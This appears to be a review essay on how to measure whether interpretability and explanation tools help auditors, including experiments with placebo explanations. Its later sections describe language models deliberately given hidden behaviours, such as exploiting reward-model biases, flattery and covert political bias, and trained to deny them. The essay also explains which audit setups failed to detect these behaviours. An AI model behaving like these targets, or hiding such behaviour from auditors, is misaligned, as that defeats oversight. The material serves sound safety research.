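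The 10 participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without any references. They also answered several seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Accuracy with synthetic images was therefore about 30 points higher than with no explanation, but 10 points lower than with photographs, which anyone with access to the network can look up. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, with 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

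The photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so studies should test that. Their reply is convincing for prediction, but supporters of synthetic images also claim that a synthetic image should isolate the feature that causes the activation, whereas photographs contain misleading coincidences, such as a dog's eye nearly always appearing with a dog's face.

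In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a network's activations. They covered part of a photograph with a plain square in one of two places and asked which version would activate the network more. The answer depends on which part of the picture causes the activation, so synthetic images should help more than other references. The 323 online participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other references, and 60% without any references.

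The no-reference group's 60% was above chance, which was again 50%. People can often guess that covering the main object in a photograph will matter more than covering the sky. Two simple rules that used no reference images, such as always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible, were right 63% of the time. The synthetic images appear to add 17 points when compared with chance, but they add only about 7 compared with the no-reference group and about 4 compared with the best simple rule.

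*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes further experiments of this kind, in which neither larger image models, larger datasets nor newer designs made individual units easier for people to interpret.

### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

An engineer might receive a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. The tag is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern in the training data that predicts the answer but has nothing to do with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would expose such a fault. Of these user studies, it is the closest to an alignment audit, because the researchers planted the fault and some participants did not know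 what to look for.

To plant a fault, the researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that the network had learned to rely on this signal, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. For a normal network, the switching rate had to stay below 10% for every class and signal.

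The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They looked at a network that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned one group that the network might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations:

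- SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as floppy ears.
- Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating of a faulty network but not change the rating of a normal one.

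| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty network. Among warned participants, only those using TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the user does not already know about the signal.

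The ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Among participants who had no warning, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a 3 and the normal one a 4, while the control group gave both a 4. The explanations apparently raised some suspicion, though a 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the network. Participants with influence functions gave both networks a 3, so that method seems to have made people more cautious in general. This difference between the methods shows up only in the ratings of the normal network. An audit study therefore needs some target models with no fault to find, as well as auditors without the tool.

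These medians are rough. Participants who received a warning and saw only predictions preferred the faulty network to the normal one, which is probably noise. A low rating also doesn't prove that someone found the fault, since people can distrust a network for the wrong reason. In one study that Rong and colleagues reviewed, participants detected bias with 88.9% accuracy but described it correctly only 66.7% of the time. Alignment audits usually require a description, which is a harder test.

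TCAV succeeded after a warning because its users have to name a concept before they can test it. Someone who suspects a hospital tag can collect images with tags and measure their effect. Without that suspicion, a user will test other concepts, and the scores for those concepts did not reveal the fault in the X-ray experiments. TCAV can therefore support a suspicion but is unlikely to prompt one. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a variant that cuts images into pieces and treats each piece as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur. Sparse autoencoders also propose concepts that the user hasn't named, so TCAV's limitation does not automatically apply to them.

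Saliency maps had a different weakness: they raised false alarms. When a normal network received an X-ray with a tag, its maps often highlighted the tag even though the network did not rely on it. An engineer who noticed the highlighted tag would have wrongly concluded that the network was faulty. With the blurred background, the faulty network's maps looked little like a correct map even when the blur was in the image, so users saw almost no sign of the fault.

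*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown faults. It compares explanations from networks with a spurious correlation to explanations from networks without one. Nobody can detect the fault this way unless the explanations differ measurably, but an auditor with a single model has no clean copy to compare it with and still has to recognise what looks wrong.

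### Would experts gain more?

Most participants in these studies were students or online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. Professionals who know their field and their tools might gain much more from an explanation.

The best support for this view comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In one experiment, factory workers looked for defective electronic products, and in another, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and one of two groups, assigned at random, also saw a heatmap explaining it. The control is therefore the right one, and the explanations improved performance. Radiologists know what a lesion looks like, so they can check whether the heatmap marks one. The students who had to predict a classifier's errors on film reviews had no comparable knowledge.

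Experts in neural networks have shown less of an advantage. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who knew image classifiers well and those who did not, and both groups did better with photographs. In the follow-up by Zimmermann and colleagues, two of the researchers who designed the experiment took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, with the same pattern across the kinds of image. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which explanations improved novices' performance and reduced experts' performance.

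An alignment auditor is in some ways more like these network experts than like the radiologist. The auditor may know a great deal about language models but has no picture of the hidden behaviour to compare with the tool's output. A skilled auditor will get more out of a tool than a student would, but expertise also helps the control group get more out of the transcripts, so the uplift could be larger or smaller.

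Simple tasks can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. Borowski and colleagues used the photographs that activated each feature map most and least, to give participants the best possible chance of answering correctly. In the harder task with partly covered photographs, the advantage of synthetic images over no images fell from about 30 points to about 7.

The objection is stronger when it concerns participants' lack of practice. The online participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and 16 on the law questions, too little time to learn a tool's quirks. Studies with professionals are usually too small to settle the question. Rong and colleagues mention one with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, and samples of that size can reveal only large effects. Researchers also often test their own inventions. *How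 explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that in about half of the publications, the user study was an add-on to a new technique. A convincing test would compare experienced auditors who had used a tool for weeks with equally experienced colleagues who had worked for the same time without it.

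## Placebo explanations

A control group without explanations can show that an explanation helped, but not that its content was responsible. People may trust a system more, or try harder, simply because they were given a reason. To separate this effect from that of the content, researchers give another group an uninformative placebo explanation, an idea that goes back to an experiment with a photocopier.

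### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use the copier in a New York university library. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first and gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

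| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to requests that come with a reason, and consider the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

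These groups are too small to support much of a theory. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the figures. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, just over two standard errors from zero. Across all requests, it raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. The difference in effect between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

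Later experiments gave conflicting results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found that people at a copier gave way much less often to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they evidently listened to the reason. Two further studies in that paper, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, though their conditions were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one their experiment became famous for. However, the blog post *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) describes a successful replication by Scott Key and colleagues with 129 students. Students who enjoy hard thinking gave way as often as the others. If that holds more widely, choosing thoughtful auditors would not protect a study from placebo effects.

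### Trust and satisfaction

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group of ten saw no explanations, another saw real ones describing how the app used calories and nutritional values, and the third saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

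Participants rated the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" from 1 to 5. The median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. On the other four statements about trust, the placebo and real-explanation groups had the same median. Eight of the ten people who read placebos felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those who read real explanations and two of those who received no explanation.

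The app always recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people did in each of the other groups. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two groups of ten about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content, since it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been persuaded by the promise rather than by the empty reason attached to it.

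*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports a larger test, in which about 80 people in each condition judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with 20 reviews per person. Random heatmaps, which highlighted as many words as the real ones, produced about 7 of the 10 percentage points that real heatmaps added to accuracy. Trust, measured as the share of decisions in which people followed the AI's prediction, was 73.4% with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one. Both were significantly higher than with the prediction alone.

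Greater trust can explain most of the gain in accuracy. The AI was right about 87% of the reviews, so people who followed it more often became more accurate whether or not they learned anything from the highlighted words. Someone who follows the AI on a share *f* of the reviews, regardless of whether it is right, can expect an accuracy of

0.87*f* + 0.13(1 − *f*) = 0.13 + 0.74*f*

For the real heatmap, *f* was 0.787, which gives a predicted accuracy of 71.2%. The participants' actual accuracy was 72.5%. They followed correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same increase in trust would have made them less accurate.

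The gap in trust between the real and random heatmaps may mean that people drew useful information from the real one, as Lai and Tan infer, or only that highlights on sensible words are more persuasive than highlights on words such as "the". Participants were certainly open to weak persuasion. Those told that the AI was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, did better than those told nothing about its accuracy, presumably because they followed it more. When the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10, trust fell by about 10 points and the difference in performance was no longer significant.

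Satisfaction is separate from trust. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen taught two chess tactics to online workers. For *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 189 people from a different website and taught them to choose the age at which Americans should start claiming retirement benefits. The two experiments used the same design but separate data. Participants practised with no explanations, placebo explanations or informative ones, then took a test without help.

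| Task | Placebo explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The move is the most advantageous | The pawn attacks the king and the rook at once |
| Retirement benefits | Claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run | This person will live long, so claiming later pays more each month |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in satisfaction between any of the groups, although the researchers had predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation. In the retirement study, the placebo and informative groups rated the AI agent so similarly that the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey is therefore unlikely to detect an empty explanation, but the evidence that empty explanations make people more satisfied is weak.

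The effect on trust may also depend on who seems to be giving the reason. Shymanski and colleagues summarise a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust when they appeared to come from a person but not when they appeared to come from a machine. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that placebos made human content moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased. A third study, by Pias and colleagues, found that placebos strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

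### Confidence

An explanation can also make people surer of their own answers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated the likely error in a forecast of one household's weekly electricity use, choosing from four sizes of error, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast, the data behind it, the forecasting model's general accuracy and a score for each input's contribution. For some judgments, they also saw a written explanation of those scores. The placebo was an explanation written for a different week.

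| Written explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this week | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another week | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The 600 judgments all concern the same 60 weeks, so they carry much less information than 600 people's answers about different cases would. The real explanation raised confidence significantly. The placebo's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.051), and the two kinds of text did not differ significantly from each other. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content, but the data are also consistent with content accounting for a third of the rise.

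The accuracy figures are weaker evidence still. The error was medium-sized in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 0.483, higher than the judges scored in any of the three conditions. On a task where the judges could not beat a constant answer, even a good explanation might not have helped. The results were also unstable. In another of the paper's experiments, judges with the same information and the same real explanations scored 0.392, almost 9 points lower than in this one.

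More worryingly, the judges were less likely to spot deliberately spoiled forecasts when they had written explanations. The researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past consumption, too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the spoiled forecasts as unreliable without explanations and 15% with them. The explanations described the false figures accurately and made the resulting forecasts sound reasonable. This experiment had no placebo group, so it can't show whether that content reassured the judges or whether any fluent text would have done the same.

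Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not people, but the results bear directly on audits conducted by AI agents. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a related study in neuroradiology, in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led readers to defer to its recommendations even when these were wrong. But people do not always ignore an explanation's content. In an image-classification study by Nourani and colleagues, which Shymanski and colleagues also summarise, users' confidence differed significantly depending on whether their heatmaps were meaningful.

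### Performance

The two teaching experiments give the clearest evidence on performance. The chess score is 1/√(moves × seconds), so people score higher when they solve a puzzle quickly and with few mistakes. The retirement score is the average distance in years from the best claiming age.

| Result | No explanation | Placebo | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
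| Chess, test (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Retirement, practice error in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Retirement, test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

During chess practice, while the agent was recommending moves, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The placebo explanations may have encouraged people to follow the agent's advice. The advantage disappeared once the recommendations stopped. In both tests, people who had received informative explanations did significantly better than people who had received placebos.

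The comparison with the group that received no explanations is less clear. In chess, the informative group's lead was not statistically significant. In the retirement task, the lead was significant for bonus payments, which fell by a quarter for every year of error, but not for the average error. The placebo group's results were statistically equivalent to those of the group without explanations, within a margin of half a year.

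Even so, the placebo group did slightly worse than the group without explanations in both tests. In the retirement task, informative explanations therefore reduced the error by 0.53 years compared with placebos but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanations. Reported alone, the first comparison would look like a clear success and the second would look inconclusive.

Two features of the experiments limit what they imply for interpretability tools. The researchers wrote the informative explanations knowing the right answers, so the results show that good teaching works, not that a tool can provide it. In the chess study, they also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the player had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They discarded a similar share from each group, but explanations are meant partly to prevent failed attempts.

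### Believing that an AI is helping

A placebo explanation can have an effect before anyone reads it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but there was no AI and the puzzles did not adapt to anyone.

The analysis of the first experiment covered 255 people. Those who believed the system was responding to their mistakes had higher expectations for their own performance than the control group did, and afterwards they still thought they had done better. Both groups solved about 71% of the puzzles. A more elaborate story, in which an AI read stress levels through the participant's webcam, did not significantly raise expectations.

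In the second experiment, 75 people each tried 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in either order. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without. They solved a little over 24 in each round (61.2% with the AI and 60.8% without). Even after doing both rounds, they still rated their performance with the imaginary AI more highly.

On average, then, belief changed people's opinion of their work but not the work itself. Kosch and colleagues did find that people who expected more from the AI also improved more with it (a correlation of 0.28), and they suggest that belief may help those who hold it strongly. Practice is another possible explanation, since people who did the AI round second had already solved dozens of puzzles, which could have raised both their expectations and their scores. Kosch and colleagues also cite evidence that beliefs can affect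 behaviour. In one study, people who knew that a game of Tetris was adapting to them played differently from people who did not know, although the adaptation was real.

These results are a reason not to rely on auditors' own reports that a new tool improved their audit. They also show that a placebo needs the same introduction as the real tool. If researchers describe one tool as a breakthrough and hand over the other without comment, they are comparing expectations as well as content. A simple check is to ask everyone to predict their score before they start, as Kosch and colleagues did, and see whether the groups' predictions match. Researchers rarely take such precautions. In a search of the human-computer interaction literature, Kosch and colleagues found 27 publications that took placebo effects seriously, only 4 of which compared a working system with a sham one.

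### How to build a placebo, and how it can fail

An ideal placebo would differ from the real explanation only in lacking useful information. It would have the same length, style, apparent effort and reading time. Each placebo in these experiments meets this standard only in part.

An empty reason repeats what the reader already knows in the form of an explanation. It is easy to write and cannot mislead anyone if written carefully, but it is hard to keep free of useful information. One of the placebos in the retirement study told participants that benefit amount, age and lifespan work together to determine the best time to claim, which could be a useful hint to a beginner. When a placebo helps in this way, the real explanation looks less valuable than it is. An empty reason such as "the model considered the request" is also a poor imitation of most interpretability tools, because it lacks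 the pages of detailed claims about a model's activations that can impress an auditor.

A random map keeps the format of a saliency map but scatters the highlights, so the reader may notice that the highlighted words make no sense. Shymanski and colleagues mention that, in the study by Nourani and colleagues, users thought the system was less accurate when its explanations went against their expectations. A random map that had this effect would make the real one look better than it is. For images, an edge detector's output would make a more convincing placebo, since it outlines the object without using the model.

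An explanation shuffled from another case, as in the electricity experiment, is real output from the tool and so has the right length, vocabulary and fluency. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the explanations at random but made sure that no week kept its own. This is probably the best available imitation of an activation verbaliser, whose descriptions are persuasive partly because they are specific. It can fail in three ways:

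- The reader notices the mismatch. An explanation that mentions high consumption in January looks wrong beside figures for July.
- The reader believes it and goes wrong. A description taken from a model that flatters its users could send an auditor looking for flattery in a model whose hidden behaviour is something else.
- Part of it is true. All 120 electricity explanations (two for each week) describe the same forecasting model, so one written for another week may still be right about which inputs usually matter.

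Participants who notice that a placebo explanation is fake, or who are misled by it, score lower, which makes the real tool look better than it is. A partly true placebo has the opposite effect. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading and false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. That seems too strict for tools that produce detailed text, because a placebo sentence with no information would lack much of what makes such text convincing. But a study that uses a shuffled placebo always also needs a no-tool group, to show whether the placebo itself lowered scores.

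Researchers can reduce the mismatch by swapping explanations only between similar cases, such as two weeks in the same season or two conversations on the same subject. This makes the placebo harder to spot but also more likely to be partly true. To check whether participants recognized the placebo, researchers can ask them which version of the tool they think they have, ideally after the first few cases, because participants with the real tool may later recognize it by how useful it has been. If the budget allows, it also helps to use two placebos that are unlikely to share a fault, such as an empty reason, which may look uninformative, and a shuffled explanation, which may mislead. If the real tool beats both by a similar margin, neither fault can easily account for its lead.

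## Auditing games with planted behaviours

The user studies and placebo experiments mostly used short tasks. An audit is more open-ended, because the auditor has to decide what to ask, which tool to use and when to stop. An auditing game keeps that freedom but has a known answer, because the organisers planted the behaviour. The organisers can give auditors different tools and measure uplift over a whole investigation. The measured uplift depends on what the auditors without the tool had to work with and, as later games showed, on how the behaviour was planted.

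### Four teams and one hidden objective

The target in Anthropic's 2025 game was the chocolate-adding model. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. The organisers recorded how long each of four teams took to discover that the model knew about these biases.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the discovery |
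|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found in more than 70 |

The team without SAEs took longer than one of the two SAE teams and less time than the other, so the table provides no evidence that SAEs save time. The two SAE teams began as one. On the first day, a researcher in New York found the planted documents before most of the team's Californian members were awake. The organisers then moved that researcher, and anyone else who had seen the solution, to a separate team. Without the split, the only SAE team would have had a time of 1.5 hours, and SAEs would have appeared to make an audit almost seven times as fast.

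Team 4's failure has several possible causes, because the team lacked both the weights and the training data, and its members came from outside Anthropic. Team 3's success suggests that the data mattered most. Team 3 had the weights but only ever prompted the model. By prefilling replies, it got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and it planned to search the training data for those terms. Before doing so, it found the documents by searching for an invented name that recurred in them, an unintended result of how the organisers had generated the text.

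One team per condition can show that something is possible, as Team 3 did by finding the objective without SAEs. Team 4's failure suggests that questioning the model was not enough by itself. But researchers can't estimate uplift from one team per condition, because they can't separate the tool's effect from the team's skill and luck. Anthropic says four teams are too few for strong claims about which approach works better.

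The later comparison with semantic search is better evidence, because it used the same sentence that Team 1 gave the model. The search ranked one of the planted documents 20th, while Team 1's researcher looked through almost 200 features before finding the right one. The researcher read the features at the full stop, and would have found the right one much sooner at the word "behaviors". But the people who ran the search already knew the answer, so the comparison can't show whether an auditor without an SAE would have thought of that query.

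### The same game with AI agents

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, which people can't do. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an agent chat, data-search and interpretability tools and had it investigate the same target. The agent won 13% of the time. It often fixated on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

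That 29-point gain came from extra attempts and better use of them, with no new tool. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. A fair no-tool baseline therefore needs the same number of attempts as the condition with the tool. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's win rates may be higher than on an unfamiliar target.

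Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target model, including the planted documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. Since researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the first SAE may have worked as an elaborate search engine for the incriminating documents. It would be much less useful in an audit where no document states the problem.

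Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run the auditing agent because it did not know about the 2025 game. To win, the agent had to establish that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model biases. The team varied both the agent's tools and the training data it could search.

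| Data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12% to 15% |
| Pretraining data, including the planted documents | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| All the training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Better than without an NLA |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment, which also reports that agents without an NLA stayed below 3% even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and read in the output that this was a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for reward-model bias in general. It did not reliably help in any condition.

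When given the pretraining data, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction. The agent did worse with access to all the training data, because it assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped in this condition, but a sentence of advice to search the pretraining data as well might have helped just as much. A baseline can be weak because the auditor searches poorly, even when it has all the necessary evidence.

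The NLA's gain without training data is the strongest result for a white-box tool in this game, but two choices may have made it larger. The researchers trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rules on 22 reports they had marked by hand, then kept them fixed for all the runs. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

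### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one target can't show whether it works on other behaviours. For the AuditBench benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

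Every behaviour was planted in two ways. Half the target models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Both groups were also trained not to confess, which worked better in some targets than in others. Each behaviour has four versions in all.

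The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target in each of 13 conditions, or 896 times per condition. In the baseline, the agent could chat with the target and change its standing instructions. Each of the other 12 conditions added one tool.

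Four of those tools were black-box. The agent could prefill the target's response, have the target write the user's next message, have it continue plain text outside the chat format, or read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent. Three further conditions used "scaffolded" versions of the first three techniques, in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

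| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, user messages or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling therefore added nothing when the agent wrote its own opening words, but added 16 points when a second model wrote them. A white-box tool that scored 45% would beat or lose to a baseline described as "chat plus prefilling", depending on which model wrote the prompts. Because of this elicitation confounder, a study has to report how well its black-box auditor used each technique, as well as which techniques were available.

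The five white-box tools were an SAE, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to output. Their average effect depended on how the researchers trained the target model.

| Behaviour learned from | Training not to confess | White-box average compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | 6.7 points higher |
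| Conversations | Less effective | Within 1 point |
| Documents | More effective | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | More effective | 3.8 points lower |

These differences nearly cancel out across the four groups. White-box tools would have looked clearly successful on a benchmark with only the first group, and harmful on one with only the last.

The average also combines tools that performed differently. One kind of steering, meant to make the target more honest, scored 22.3% overall, 13 points below chat alone. Based on the published figures, the other four white-box tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone. The activation oracle and the second kind of steering did best, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

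### One behaviour, several baselines

Sheshadri and colleagues highlight a case where the SAE did help. The target model, trained on documents, expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, so an agent that doesn't raise the subject is unlikely to notice the bias. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

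| What the agent had | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Chat and an SAE | 8 |
| Chat and an activation oracle | 14 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 15 |

With the SAE, the agent scores 44 points higher than with chat alone and 44 points lower than with scaffolded prefilling. The account of how the SAE led the agent to the answer is true whichever baseline is used. A developer who published only that account and the comparison with chat alone would have a convincing example of discovery by interpretability, even though an agent using scaffolded prefilling would have found the behaviour almost every time without looking inside the model.

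This case may also overstate how well the tools work, because its target was one of the 12, out of 56, on which Sheshadri and colleagues refined them. All 12 came from the groups in which training not to confess had been less effective, where white-box tools also did better. Refining the tools on these targets could explain part of the difference between the groups, though the targets that confess less readily may also be harder to audit.

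In a second highlighted case, none of the white-box tools helped. The target that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely found this through chat alone. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the target treated staff of different AI companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

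AuditBench does not have a prior-only baseline, since the agent can chat with the target in all 13 conditions. Such a baseline matters because the agent may submit ten guesses, and some behaviours are faults anyone might suspect in a chatbot. If a stock list of ten suspicions covered 4 of the 14 behaviours, a guesser who never contacted the targets would score 29%. The agent does not seem to have relied on such a list. A tendency to agree with mistaken users is an obvious guess, yet the agent identified it in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone. Comparisons between tools are still fair, because every condition allows ten guesses, but the success rates don't measure how much the agent learned from the targets.

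Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not count false alarms. By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models when they tested an audit for sabotage.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence often failed to raise the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. To assess the evidence, they ran each tool on the targets without an agent and asked a language model whether the output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour.

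Part of the gap may arise because the judge compares the output with a known answer, which is much easier than working out the answer from the output. A feature about programming contests looks informative to someone who knows that the target cheats on programming problems, but to anyone else it is one feature among many. Giving the judge output from a different target, as a placebo, would show how often it reports a connection that isn't there.

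Sheshadri and colleagues examined the agent's runs and found three causes.

First, agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, so the technique revealed nothing new. Scaffolding helps because it makes many varied attempts without relying on the agent's judgement.

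Tools also distracted agents from better strategies. Agents with Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. They found the tendency to agree with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering caused more trouble, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agents followed these false leads.

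The third cause is that agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the target that cheats on programming problems, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Black-box evidence led to similar mistakes. Petri's summaries described how another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

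In the earlier equation, distraction lowers B, the score with a placebo tool, because even a tool with no useful information can draw the auditor away from the transcript. Underuse and misreading keep W, the score with the real tool, below what the tool's information would allow. An experiment with only a chat condition and a tool condition can't separate these effects. Adding a placebo condition, such as SAE features from another target, would at least show how much of a low score comes from distraction.

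Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer close to the strongest model available. But uplift will not necessarily grow, because a more capable agent should write better prompts as well as interpret features better, and in AuditBench better prompts helped more than any white-box tool.

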